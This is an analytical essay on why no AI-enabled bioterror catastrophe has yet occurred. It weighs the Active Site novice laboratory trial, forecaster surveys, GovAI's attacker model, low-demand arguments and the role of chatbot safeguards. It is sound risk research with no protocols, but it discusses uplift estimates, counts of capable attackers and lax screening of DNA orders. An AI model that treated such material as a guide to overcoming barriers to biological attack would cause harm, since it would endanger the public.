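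Small events are a guide to large ones only if both have similar causes, and JASON pointed out that studying the small events alone could not reveal that the causes differ. The known cases of terrorists using AI involve reconnaissance, attack planning and explosives. More cases like these would show that terrorists find AI useful, but would be little evidence of whether anyone can use it to grow a virus.

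Laboratory trials come closer to the difficult step, and researchers can repeat them with each new model. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to predict the result of Active Site's trial with novices. The median forecast was that 27% of the chatbot group would complete all three core tasks, but only 5% did. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning this, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not explain the whole change. Even so, the change is much larger than a year without an attack could justify.

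The forecasters also considered a worse result. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with chatbots and 5% without, the median estimate would rise to 0.7%. That increase is modest given that novices with chatbots would be five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, which suggests that the forecasters thought much of the difficulty lay outside laboratory work.

### Attacks that nobody recognises

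A count of zero is stronger evidence of absence when the search was more thorough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends checking how thoroughly a study that found no harm searched for it, how many patients were followed, and for how long. *Missing data as data* applies the same reasoning to crime. If 99% of a city's residents report no burglaries, burglary there is at least rare, but the same report from only 10% of them would be much weaker evidence.

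The Poisson formula can account for this. If investigators recognise a share d of the events, the probability of a clean record becomes e^(−λnd), and the rule of three gives a limit of 3/(nd) instead of 3/n. If the two people above had been predicting plots and the police uncovered only one in ten, they should have expected 0.4 and 0.1 discoveries a year. The ratio for an empty year would then be 0.74 instead of 0.05, so a year without discovered plots would do much less to distinguish their predictions.

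Even for a catastrophe, d may be below 1, because the origin of an outbreak can stay in doubt for decades. Almost half a century after the 1977 influenza outbreak, GovAI lists it as only "potentially" an accidental release. It describes Bruce Ivins only as the suspected sender of the 2001 anthrax letters.

Uncertainty about whether investigators would recognize a misuse catastrophe makes the absence of known cases slightly weaker evidence than it seems. If they would miss half of all such catastrophes, three years without a known one would put the upper limit on the rate at two a year instead of one, and neither limit rules out any rate the forecasters proposed. But someone who claims that a catastrophe has already happened unnoticed would have to point to an epidemic or other disaster since 2023 that killed enough people to count and whose cause is still in doubt.

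### Whether survivors see a biased record

If an attack had killed everyone, nobody would be left to observe it, so survivors would see a record without such an attack however great the danger had been. On this argument, the likelihood ratio for a year without extinction is exactly 1, and survivors can't learn anything from the record about the risk of extinction.

Philosophers disagree about whether that is right. In a thought experiment by John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have lived to see any other outcome, but would still have good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. Similarly, surviving for a long time might be evidence that the danger was small.

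The dispute matters little for the catastrophes in these forecasts. A toll of 100,000 is about one person in 80,000 worldwide, so nearly everyone would be alive to notice. Even if an attack killed half of humanity, and survivors reasoned as though they might equally well have been among the dead, a tenfold shift would take about 380 years instead of 190. The bias becomes severe only for events that leave almost no one alive.

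## The explanation that AI does not remove the main obstacles

Starting an epidemic deliberately takes much more than knowing how. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2024) describes a series of steps from a malicious intention to an idea, biological data such as a genome, a live organism, and finally its release. The attack fails if any step fails. A chatbot helps mostly with information, which matters in the early steps, while the later ones require specialist training, equipment and materials. The paper concludes that an attack may remain unlikely even if AI makes the information much easier to get.

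### How much one link can matter

The disputed premises are that AI mainly supplies information and that a lack of information was never what stopped most would-be attackers. Hardly anyone disputes that every step of an attack has to succeed.

Some invented numbers show why the second premise matters. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting the information right, a 10% chance of managing the hands-on work, a 20% chance of obtaining the materials, and a 10% chance of producing enough and releasing it effectively. The overall chance of success is the product of these, or 1 in 1,000. An AI system that supplied perfect information would raise it only to 1 in 500. But if the chance of getting the information right had been 1%, perfect information would make success a hundred times more likely. In general, removing an obstacle that people get past with probability p multiplies the chance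 of success by 1/p. The argument therefore works only if the information was already fairly easy to get, and Barak doubts that this is true of biological weapons.

The first premise matters because gains at different steps multiply. If AI doubled the attacker's chances at each of the four steps, success would become 16 times as likely.

Researchers can study most of these steps without any attack, which makes the obstacle explanation the easiest of the four to test. They can ask volunteers to grow cells, and they can test access to materials by placing orders. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. This is evidence that materials are not a firm obstacle, with or without AI. Researchers can't observe the intentions of people who hide them, or what a blocked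 user would have done next. Release is also much harder to study safely. In 2024, Peppin and colleagues knew of no experiment connecting information from a chatbot to any later step.

Researchers tested the information link first, and the early results favoured the sceptics. In a RAND Corporation study, 45 people planned a biological attack on paper, and those with a chatbot did not score significantly higher than those with only the internet. OpenAI found no significant benefit from GPT-4 in a study of 100 participants. But the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that novices with newer models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. These later results contradict the claim that chatbots add nothing to a search engine, at least for desk work.

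### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of Active Site's trial with 153 novices. The volunteers worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. They told the volunteers what to achieve, but not how to do it or which of the supplied materials they needed. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

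The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology answers, so safeguards cannot explain the result. When a real plot fails, by contrast, it is hard to tell whether it failed because the work was difficult or because a chatbot refused to help.

The trial's preregistered main measure was the share of each group that completed three core tasks, which together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI completed all three, as did five without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* breaks the results down by task.

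| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a true tripling.

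If AI made no difference, a trial like this would find no significant benefit about 95% of the time. If AI doubled the odds, the trial would still find none 64% of the time, which gives a rough likelihood ratio of 0.67. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would then give the doubling a 40% chance. The same calculation for a tripling gives 22%. The actual counts are somewhat stronger evidence against a benefit than the lack of significance alone, because the AI group did slightly worse, but they are still easily consistent with a modest benefit.

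The secondary results suggest that AI helped. The AI group grew cells about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at this task, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. They used this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had chosen in advance.

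Five novices in the internet group completed all three core tasks in at most 156 hours, with no AI and no teacher. A catastrophe needs only one capable attacker, so anyone who thinks basic laboratory work is the decisive obstacle has to explain why about one novice in 15 got past it. The five were still far from being able to make a weapon. The researchers had simplified some of the tasks, and the virus is generally easier to make than influenza.

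### What forecasters expected

Hardly any group of forecasters predicted this result. Before it was known, Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median virologist expected 30% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, but they also expected AI to help substantially. The virologists overestimated the novices even without AI, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it was to learn, but 17 people are too few to show that.

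Among the 15 forecasters who had predicted the trial best, the median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.18% to 0.10% after they learned the result. The forecasters as a group lowered their estimates of what novices could do in a laboratory much more than their estimates of outbreak risk.

When the forecasters were asked to imagine a trial in which 50% of participants completed the core tasks, instead of 5%, they put the outbreak risk at 1.3% instead of 0.3%. Success in the laboratory would be ten times as common, but the risk would be only about four times as high, as we should expect from people who partly accept the obstacle argument. Some of the remaining difficulty presumably lies in obtaining materials and releasing a pathogen, and some in the small number of people who want to try. The forecasts also include laboratory accidents, which novices' skills may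 hardly affect.

### The gap between the trial and an attack

The volunteers had several advantages over an attacker. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and nobody had to hide what they were doing. The volunteers also did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that the volunteers could set up a laboratory or complete such a project by themselves.

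But the trial was also harder than real life in some respects. The volunteers could work for only four hours a day over eight weeks, could not study at home, and could not ask anyone for help. A determined attacker might take a year, recruit a friend with a biology degree, or practise one technique until it worked. Some volunteers barely used the AI, and 40% of those who had it never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. However, people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, so using them more might not have helped much.

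Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, says in a post for the AI-testing nonprofit METR (2026) that nobody yet knows whether such experiments overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world. He also notes that the trial covered only novices. A trained biologist might gain more from AI, because an expert can recognise a wrong answer and knows what to ask next. If so, a null result with novices does not show that AI gives little help to the people best placed to attack.

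### Lack of practice or bad advice

Sceptics usually explain the result by tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to write down and learned mainly by doing. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object that the term covers very different skills. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills, which thousands of high-school students learn for an annual biology competition.

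The trial supports them on growing cells, which more than half of the internet group managed, far more than the researchers had expected. It gives less support to the idea that a novice can quickly combine all the basic skills. Their argument is also a problem for anyone who expects AI to make a large difference. If hundreds of thousands of people already have the necessary skills, lack of skill cannot be the main reason attacks are so rare, and a chatbot that teaches those skills removes an obstacle that many people do not face.

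Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another reason for the poor results in the volunteers' chats and notebooks. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right materials and method before doing any bench work. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked, and 12 succeeded. That puts the success rate at the bench as high as 41%, instead of the 21% that had made the hands-on work look like the bottleneck.

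The 41% may overstate how well novices in general would do, since people who choose well are probably also more careful in hands-on work. Even so, the reanalysis weakens the case that the poor overall result reflects an obstacle AI cannot remove. Better models can fix bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes. These models also handle badly written questions better.

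### When sceptics change their objection

Amodei says sceptics claimed in 2023 that all the necessary information was on Google. When chatbots began to provide more than that, he says, they "retreated" to the objection that the models were not useful through the whole process of getting a weapon. He thinks this objection is now failing too. He writes that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. Active Site's 95% range for a typical laboratory task includes a doubling but ends just short of a tripling, though the two sets of measurements may not cover the same kind of work.

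He does not name anyone who retreated. Peppin and colleagues made both objections in the same 2024 paper, and they cited work on the physical barriers from 2013 and 2014, well before ChatGPT. A sceptic who held both views from the start has lost one argument but did not invent the other to escape the evidence.

A sceptic who believes that several barriers prevent catastrophe should become less confident when one of them falls, even if the others remain. Suppose the sceptic believes in three barriers (information, hands-on skill and release) and thinks each has an 80% chance of being enough by itself to stop a novice with AI. If the barriers are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If the information barrier falls, the chance rises to 4%, and if hands-on skill falls too, it rises to 20%. After the first loss, the sceptic can still be 96% confident that the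 novice would be stopped, but should accept that the risk is five times as great. Confidence should drop further if the barriers aren't independent. When one barrier falls because AI improved faster than the sceptic expected, the next may fall for the same reason.

Sceptics who change their objection appear to be learning if they admit that the old one failed, become less confident, and say what would refute the new one. Whether the end-to-end objection meets this last condition depends on what it means. If it means that nobody has used AI to carry out a complete attack, only an attack could refute it. If it means that novices with AI cannot get through the whole laboratory process, a trial with a harmless organism could refute it. Such a trial could also test Amodei's belief that models without safeguards are approaching the point where they could take someone with a degree in science or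 engineering, but not biology, through the whole process of making a bioweapon. If participants succeeded in that trial and a sceptic then objected that release is difficult, the sceptic would be relying on the step with the least evidence either way.

### When worried readers call a result out of date

People who fear AI misuse can always reply, correctly, that a reassuring trial tested old models. Developers launched four new frontier models while Active Site's trial was running, and Hong and colleagues published the results about six months after it ended. The first such trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Righetti thinks later ones could be quicker and would like at least two a year. Even at that pace, a newer model would usually be out by the time the results were published.

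The reply that AI has improved since the trial is reasonable only if it comes with a prediction, because otherwise it can be repeated after every trial. Rodriguez and colleagues identify particular mistakes, report that newer models avoid them, and suggest that a new trial could find a larger benefit. If a repeat with 2026 models found the same poor results even though the models had given good advice, that would be evidence against their explanation.

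No repeat of Active Site's study with newer models seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest work is by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The institute also found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This finding does not by itself show how much AI helped, since a few of Active Site's volunteers succeeded without it.

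After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in a 2030 repeat. A trial of the same size could not reliably distinguish 7% from 5%, so if the forecasters are right, the next result will probably look like another null result. A trial of that size would probably detect a benefit of 15 percentage points, METR's example of a larger effect that would help people judge the implications for biosecurity.

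## The explanation that few people want to attack this way

Five novices in Active Site's trial completed the core laboratory tasks with only the internet, and many professional biologists could do far more. The low-demand explanation, that hardly anyone wants to use such skills to start an epidemic, could be true for three reasons. Almost nobody may want mass death, those who do may prefer guns and bombs, or the few who would choose biology may lack the patience. Each reason leads to different predictions, so evidence against one may not count against the others.

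### Malice, weapons and patience

The United States has five to eight homicides a year per 100,000 people, and GovAI notes that the wish to kill hundreds of thousands of strangers is far rarer. If this rarity explains why no catastrophe has happened, plots to cause mass death should be uncommon with any weapon and stay uncommon as weapons become easier to get. Several known biological incidents fit this explanation, including two that Olvera lists, a Salmonella attack meant to influence a local election and a release of fruit flies against Californian crops. Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons before it turned to sarin, does not fit it well. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies the bigger danger as such cults and "nihilistic violent extremists", the FBI's term for people who hate society and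 want it to collapse.

CSIS argues that most terrorists have good reason to avoid biological weapons. Guns and several kinds of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. A failed experiment can expose a group to the police and waste scarce money, so groups tend to keep to methods that work. They also do not want to infect their supporters, and Olvera points out that a group could hardly vaccinate its own people without revealing the plan. The Hudson Institute summarises the scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent extremists typically adopt technology that is cheap, simple, easy to hide and sold off the shelf. For example, an attacker used smart glasses for reconnaissance in New Orleans.

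If terrorists' choice of weapon explains the absence of AI misuse catastrophes, we would expect them to use AI for conventional attacks. There are now many such cases. Indian investigators reportedly say that a man accused over the Delhi bombing of November 2025 used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn how to make a rocket. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026) cites the Las Vegas Cybertruck bombing of January 2025, which police described as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) identifies at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025.

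These cases do little to separate low demand from the obstacle explanation, because an attacker who wanted a virus but found it too hard to make might also use a bomb. It would help to know which weapons the attackers considered and why they rejected them. Some former Boko Haram members told Juelich that the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* (2026). Their account would support the obstacle explanation if the group dropped the idea because the weapons looked too hard to make, and low demand if it decided that bombs served its aims better.

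Better AI may not make attackers more likely to choose biological weapons. Olvera observes that AI's help with planning also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier, so biological weapons gain no clear advantage. Her argument assumes that attackers weigh costs and benefits, but GovAI notes that many sources consider terrorists poor strategists. Her argument also applies better to groups than to lone attackers, who have fewer people they would want to spare.

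GovAI estimates that, of people willing to work on a biological weapon for a month, 32% would keep going for three months, 16% for six months, 8% for a year and 4% for two years. Luca Righetti, who wrote the GovAI report, based these figures on past terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters, and checked them against how long people stick to diets and gym memberships. If impatience explains the absence of attacks, investigators should find abandoned projects, such as barely used equipment or chat logs that stop after a few weeks. AI could make impatience less of an obstacle by speeding up the work. On GovAI's figures, cutting a year's work to three months would quadruple the number of people who last long enough to finish.

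### Whether skilled people are less willing

Amodei suggests that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. Somebody who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Exceptions such as Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, become famous because they are unusual. Amodei fears that AI will break the correlation by giving a virologist's skill to a "disturbed loner" who has the motive but not the discipline. People who gained the ability from AI would then be more dangerous, on average, than those who already have it.

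GovAI assumes the opposite. Its central estimate is that 0.3 in every million people with a PhD in laboratory biology would try to make an epidemic virus in a given year, compared with 0.03 per million people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and 0.01 per million of everyone else. Righetti reasons that biologists are more likely to think of the idea and to expect it to work. He cites Bruce Ivins, the anthrax researcher suspected of sending the 2001 letters, as a reason to give experts a higher rate, whereas Amodei cites him as a rare exception.

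Both views could be partly right. Biologists may be less likely than other people to want to commit mass murder, while the few who do are more likely to choose a virus. AI might then make a virus seem feasible to violent people who would never have considered one, which is what Amodei fears. Among the experts and forecasters who reviewed GovAI's model, four argued that people with technical degrees are less likely to radicalise, and two argued that they are more likely to.

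The difficulty of an attack can itself reduce the number of people who want to attempt one. Someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success has less reason to begin than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. In GovAI's model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the laboratory success rate of science graduates rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only the share of them willing to attack rises to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

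### A motive that "only has to materialize once"

Amodei thinks the best objection to his warning is that few people want to carry out a biological attack, and says he has rarely seen anyone raise it. He grants that such an attack may infect the attacker, doesn't suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people, and is hard to aim at anyone in particular. Most disturbed people may also lack the patience for months of work, even with an AI system guiding them.

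Amodei nevertheless calls this "very flimsy protection". However rare the motive is, he writes, "it only has to materialize once." Disturbed people's motives can change for no reason, and ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers will put in great time and effort. Advances in biology might also one day allow attacks on people of a particular ancestry, which would add a new motive.

That is a good reason to take a small probability seriously when millions of lives are at stake. It is incomplete as a forecast, because it includes no date by which an attack should have happened, and because someone with the motive must also be able to finish the work and release the result.

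Amodei offers something closer to a testable claim. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk across "millions of people and a few years of time". Suppose that means five million capable people over three years, or 15 million person-years. If each person is as willing to attack as GovAI thinks science graduates are today, the expected number of attacks is 15 million × 0.03 per million, or 0.45, and the chance of at least one is 36%. If they are a hundred times less willing, the chance falls to about 0.5%. Amodei and his critics may therefore agree about what AI can do and still disagree widely about the danger.

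### Why one attack would not settle it

The claim that very few people want to attack this way is about a rate, and rare events still happen. Almost no American wants to kill the president, yet GovAI cites a list of 32 plots to do so since the Second World War. If someone expected one biological attack every 50 years, an attack next spring would not refute them, although it would be evidence for a higher rate. A decade without an attack would not prove that the motive is rare either, because a count of zero rules out only high rates.

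The claim therefore needs a number. Out of eight billion people, "very few" could mean that a dozen would try if they could, or that ten thousand would. If AI made everyone capable, ten thousand willing people would cause a catastrophe.

### Few capable people or few willing ones

Even if we knew the attack rate precisely, we could not work out from it how many people want to attack. The expected number of attacks a year is the number of capable people multiplied by their propensity, which is the chance that any one of them attacks in a given year. If 20,000 people are capable and their propensity is one in a million, we should expect 0.02 attacks a year, or one every 50 years. If only 50 people are capable but their propensity is one in 2,500, the expected number is also 0.02. Any record of attacks is practically as likely in one case as in the other, so the likelihood ratio stays at about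 1 however long we wait. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because the product can be estimated from the data but its two factors cannot.

Olvera reports two differing expert counts of Americans with the resources to misuse viral genomes. For one, Matt Sharkey of the RAND Corporation began with about 100,000 faculty members and doctoral students in academic biology. After allowing for skills and equipment, he estimated that 20,000 to 30,000 were technically capable, and that 6,000 to 10,000 of those would work out the method from published papers by themselves. Including the private sector could raise the 6,000 to 10,000 figure by half or even triple it.

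Michael Montague started with a larger group, 400,000 to 700,000 people, including technicians and scientists in industry. But he assumed that only one in ten knows how to activate an assembled genome, that one laboratory in ten has the right equipment, and that one person in 100 could work there unsupervised for several hundred days. That leaves 40 to 70 people. The two men disagreed mainly about how hard the activation step is and whether anyone would notice a colleague using the laboratory at night.

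The absence of attacks is consistent with both counts of capable people. Sharkey's count implies that these people must be very unwilling to attack. If Montague is right that there are only 50, we can infer little about their willingness, because a group that small would seldom attack even if each member were fairly dangerous.

Other evidence can rule out some combinations. A propensity of one in 2,500 a year is 40 per 100,000, at least five times the American homicide rate, and it is hard to believe that biologists attempt mass murder more often than Americans commit murder. If Montague is right that only 50 people are capable of an attack, the true rate of attacks is therefore probably far below 0.02 a year. At a propensity of one in a million, those 50 people would produce one attack every 20,000 years on average, and the scarcity of capable people would explain the record almost by itself.

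AI could break the tie by making more people capable. The table shows what would happen if it added 10,000 people to each group.

| Situation | Expected attacks a year if 20,000 were capable before AI | Expected attacks a year if 50 were capable before AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Newcomers are as willing as the people already capable | 0.03 | 4.02 |
| Newcomers' propensity is one in a million | 0.03 | 0.03 |
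| Newcomers' propensity is one in 10,000 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

If newcomers resemble the people who were already capable, a single year would give a nearly conclusive test of this explanation. The chance of no attacks that year would be 97% if 20,000 people had been capable at the start, but 2% if 50 had been.

But nobody has to assume that newcomers resemble the existing experts. Someone who believes in 50 dangerous experts can say that the newcomers are ordinary people with a propensity of one in a million, and the tie returns. Supporters of the low-demand explanation can defend it in the same way. If AI plainly makes thousands more people capable and no attack follows, they can say that the newcomers were unwilling too. If an attack happens, they can say that this group was unusual. To rule this out, they would have to state the newcomers' propensity in advance, and researchers would have to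 use laboratory trials to estimate how many newcomers there are.

### How GovAI's model separates the factors

GovAI's model of lone-actor epidemic terrorism estimates capability and willingness separately. To estimate capability, it takes the number of people who have a given level of education and enough money, then multiplies it by the share who could make a virus in a laboratory and the share of those who could also get the materials and avoid arrest. The central estimate is 89,000 capable people worldwide, with a 90% range of 23,000 to 405,000. Multiplying the number of capable people by their propensity to attack gives about a 1% chance of an attack each year, and Righetti thinks about one attack in five would cause an epidemic.

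Because the factors are separate, a new laboratory trial can correct the capability estimate without changing the willingness estimate. The willingness estimate is based on much rougher evidence. Rose Hadshar, whose analysis Righetti draws on, found about two people with science degrees in 30 years who might have switched to an epidemic virus. Righetti converts this to a rate of about 0.01 per million a year. A comparison with presidential assassination attempts gives 0.1, and his own figure for science graduates is 0.03.

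In the scenario where AI coaches people through the laboratory work and the planning, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, to 981,000, but the risk of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newcomers belong to groups that Righetti considers less willing than biologists. He doubles the willingness of everyone without a biology PhD, reasoning that more people will try something likelier to work. His estimate of the yearly risk is 1.05%. Multiplying out his central values gives about 0.7% without this doubling, and nearly 7% if everyone capable were as willing as the biology PhDs, so the estimate depends heavily on his assumption about newcomers.

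The six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave median estimates close to Righetti's, but they had read a draft with his reasoning first, so their agreement is not independent support. Individual reviewers disagreed widely, and for several factors some of their 90% ranges did not overlap. The median superforecaster's range for the willingness of science graduates was about three times as high as Righetti's. The median specialist expected AI to raise the number of capable people to 350,000, about a third of Righetti's figure. One reviewer considered raising the estimate of willingness in the AI scenario but decided that this was too speculative, while another expected willingness to rise for everyone, most of all among science graduates.

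People who had not seen Righetti's figures differed even more. In the larger 2025 survey, estimates for science graduates ranged from about 0.01 to 100 attempts per million people a year. Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question. At 100 per million, the world's roughly 20 million science graduates with enough money would make 2,000 attempts a year, each involving at least a month of work. Somebody would surely have noticed, so the highest estimates can already be tested and rejected.

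### Plots, purchases and requests

Plots are the clearest evidence of whether people want to attack this way, because the plotters have already chosen a weapon. In September 2026, Indian investigators charged a doctor and two other men over an alleged plot, linked to Islamic State, to poison people in public places with ricin, according to IBTimes UK's *Doctor Charged in ISIS-Linked 'Bio-Terror' Plot To Carry Out Mass Poisoning* (2026). If the charges are true, the case is evidence against the views that almost nobody wants mass death and that those who do will always choose guns and bombs. But ricin doesn't spread from person to person, so the case is only weak evidence that anyone wants to start an epidemic.

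Hadshar's two cases in 30 years suggest a stricter test. If that rate still holds, the chance of two or more new cases in the next three years is about 2%. If demand has risen tenfold, it is about 59%. Two or more cases would favour the higher rate by about 34 to 1, and none would favour the old rate by about 6 to 1. Deciding what counts as a case is difficult, since Hadshar had to judge what past plotters would have done with better tools.

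The public record is also incomplete. GovAI counts about eight public ricin incidents in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually set out to use it. If the police disclose only one plot in 30, a short public list is weak evidence that few people want to attack this way. Security services could test the claim better than outsiders, provided they count abandoned and foiled plots as well as attacks.

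Demand can also change. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, so a low rate in one decade does not guarantee a low rate in the next. COVID-19 partly tested the low-demand explanation by showing everyone how much damage a virus can do. If terrorist groups had lacked interest in pandemics only because they had not thought of them, their interest should have grown, but GovAI reports that it does not seem to have grown in Islamic State or al-Qaeda. This supports the low-demand explanation for organised groups, but is weaker evidence about loners.

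A purchase shows more commitment than a question, because it costs money and can expose the buyer. Ordering DNA from a dangerous virus under a false name, with no laboratory job, would be strong evidence of intent. Buying ordinary laboratory equipment would be very weak evidence, since hobbyists and small companies buy it too. A lack of suspicious orders suggests that few people want to attack this way only where sellers check orders, and many do not.

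Requests to chatbots are the most plentiful evidence but the hardest to interpret, because students, journalists and safety testers all ask about pathogens. Even the scientists whom Anthropic blocked in September 2026 may have meant no harm. Persistent requests are more informative. GovAI counts someone as trying only after at least a month of effort, so a user who hid their purpose and returned week after week with practical problems would be evidence against both low demand and the supposed lack of patience. If developers searched carefully and found almost no such users, that would favour low demand, but only if would-be attackers were using monitored chatbots rather than open-weight models.

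## The explanation that safeguards stopped the attacks

Developers can count refused requests and banned accounts, but the safeguard explanation depends on what those users would have done with the answers.

### Catastrophes with and without safeguards

As far as anyone knows, no AI misuse catastrophe has happened with the safeguards in place, so the number they prevented is the number that would have happened without them. The explanation is true only if that number is at least one. Nobody can observe it, because the safeguards were there.

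In the earlier example with 200 would-be attackers, safeguards that stop nine attempts in ten cut the expected number of catastrophes over two years from four to 0.4, preventing 3.6. If only five people would try, the same safeguards would cut the expected number from 0.1 to 0.01, preventing 0.09. In both cases, the most likely outcome is two years without a catastrophe.

A₀ also depends on which safeguards we imagine removing. A world without chatbot filters differs from one where companies also stop checking DNA orders, so anyone who credits "safeguards" has to say which ones.

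Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) comes close to describing both numbers, though it puts no figure on either. It considers people who get months of a chatbot's help with a known biological weapon, and calls this "a very significant threat model in the absence of the safeguards". With the safeguards, it rates the contribution of Anthropic's models to catastrophic risk from such weapons as "very low but not negligible".

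Anthropic is unsure how well its test results carry over to real attacks, which makes A₀ uncertain too. It does not know how skilled attackers are, and it has to test on harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. In one trial, people spent two days planning how to acquire a bioweapon. Those with an unprotected version of Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, against 25% for those with only the internet, but all of them made critical errors. The model clearly helped with planning, but the trial gives little reason to think that any of these people would have succeeded. Newer models may make fewer mistakes.

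### The preparedness paradox

Successful prevention can make a danger look exaggerated, an effect known as the preparedness paradox. If a city raises its flood wall and the next storm does no damage, residents may decide that the wall was a waste of money. They could be right, but they can't tell from the lack of damage alone whether the higher wall prevented a flood or the storm was too weak to cause one.

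The year-2000 computer problem arose because many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments spent about US$300 billion on preparations, according to Down To Earth, while The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) put the global cost at nearly £400 billion. When the date came, there were only minor problems.

The economist John Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that "everyone claimed victory". People who had expected little trouble said they had been right, and supporters of the repairs took credit for the lack of problems. A few who had predicted the collapse of civilisation suggested that it had happened and that somebody was hiding it.

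Some countries had prepared much less, so their results give a rough indication of A₀. Experts had expected dire results in Italy and Russia, and the US State Department had warned travellers about Russia and three of its neighbours. These countries had little more trouble than the ones that had spent heavily. Quiggin (2005), in *Y2K scare*, concluded that much of the spending was wasted, and that evidence available by early 1999 should have been enough to justify a cheaper policy of "fix on failure", or repairing systems only when they break.

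Others doubted that the comparison was fair. The CFO pointed out that the less prepared countries generally depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong. In *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, a news report reposted by the Cult Education Institute, experts thought that many countries had worked hard in the last few months with help from those that had started early. They added that readiness ratings often relied on scarce data. Down To Earth objected that people who call the problem overblown forget about software patches. A company that did nothing else might still have installed programs that others had paid to repair.

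The comparison is therefore fairly good evidence that the last part of the spending achieved little, but much weaker evidence that the problem would have been harmless if nobody had fixed anything. To estimate A₀ properly, we would need a group that faced the same danger but did not benefit from anyone else's protection.

### From a blocked request to a prevented attack

Blocking a request prevents an attack only if the user meant harm, would have finished the attack with the model's help but not without it, and could not get the same help elsewhere.

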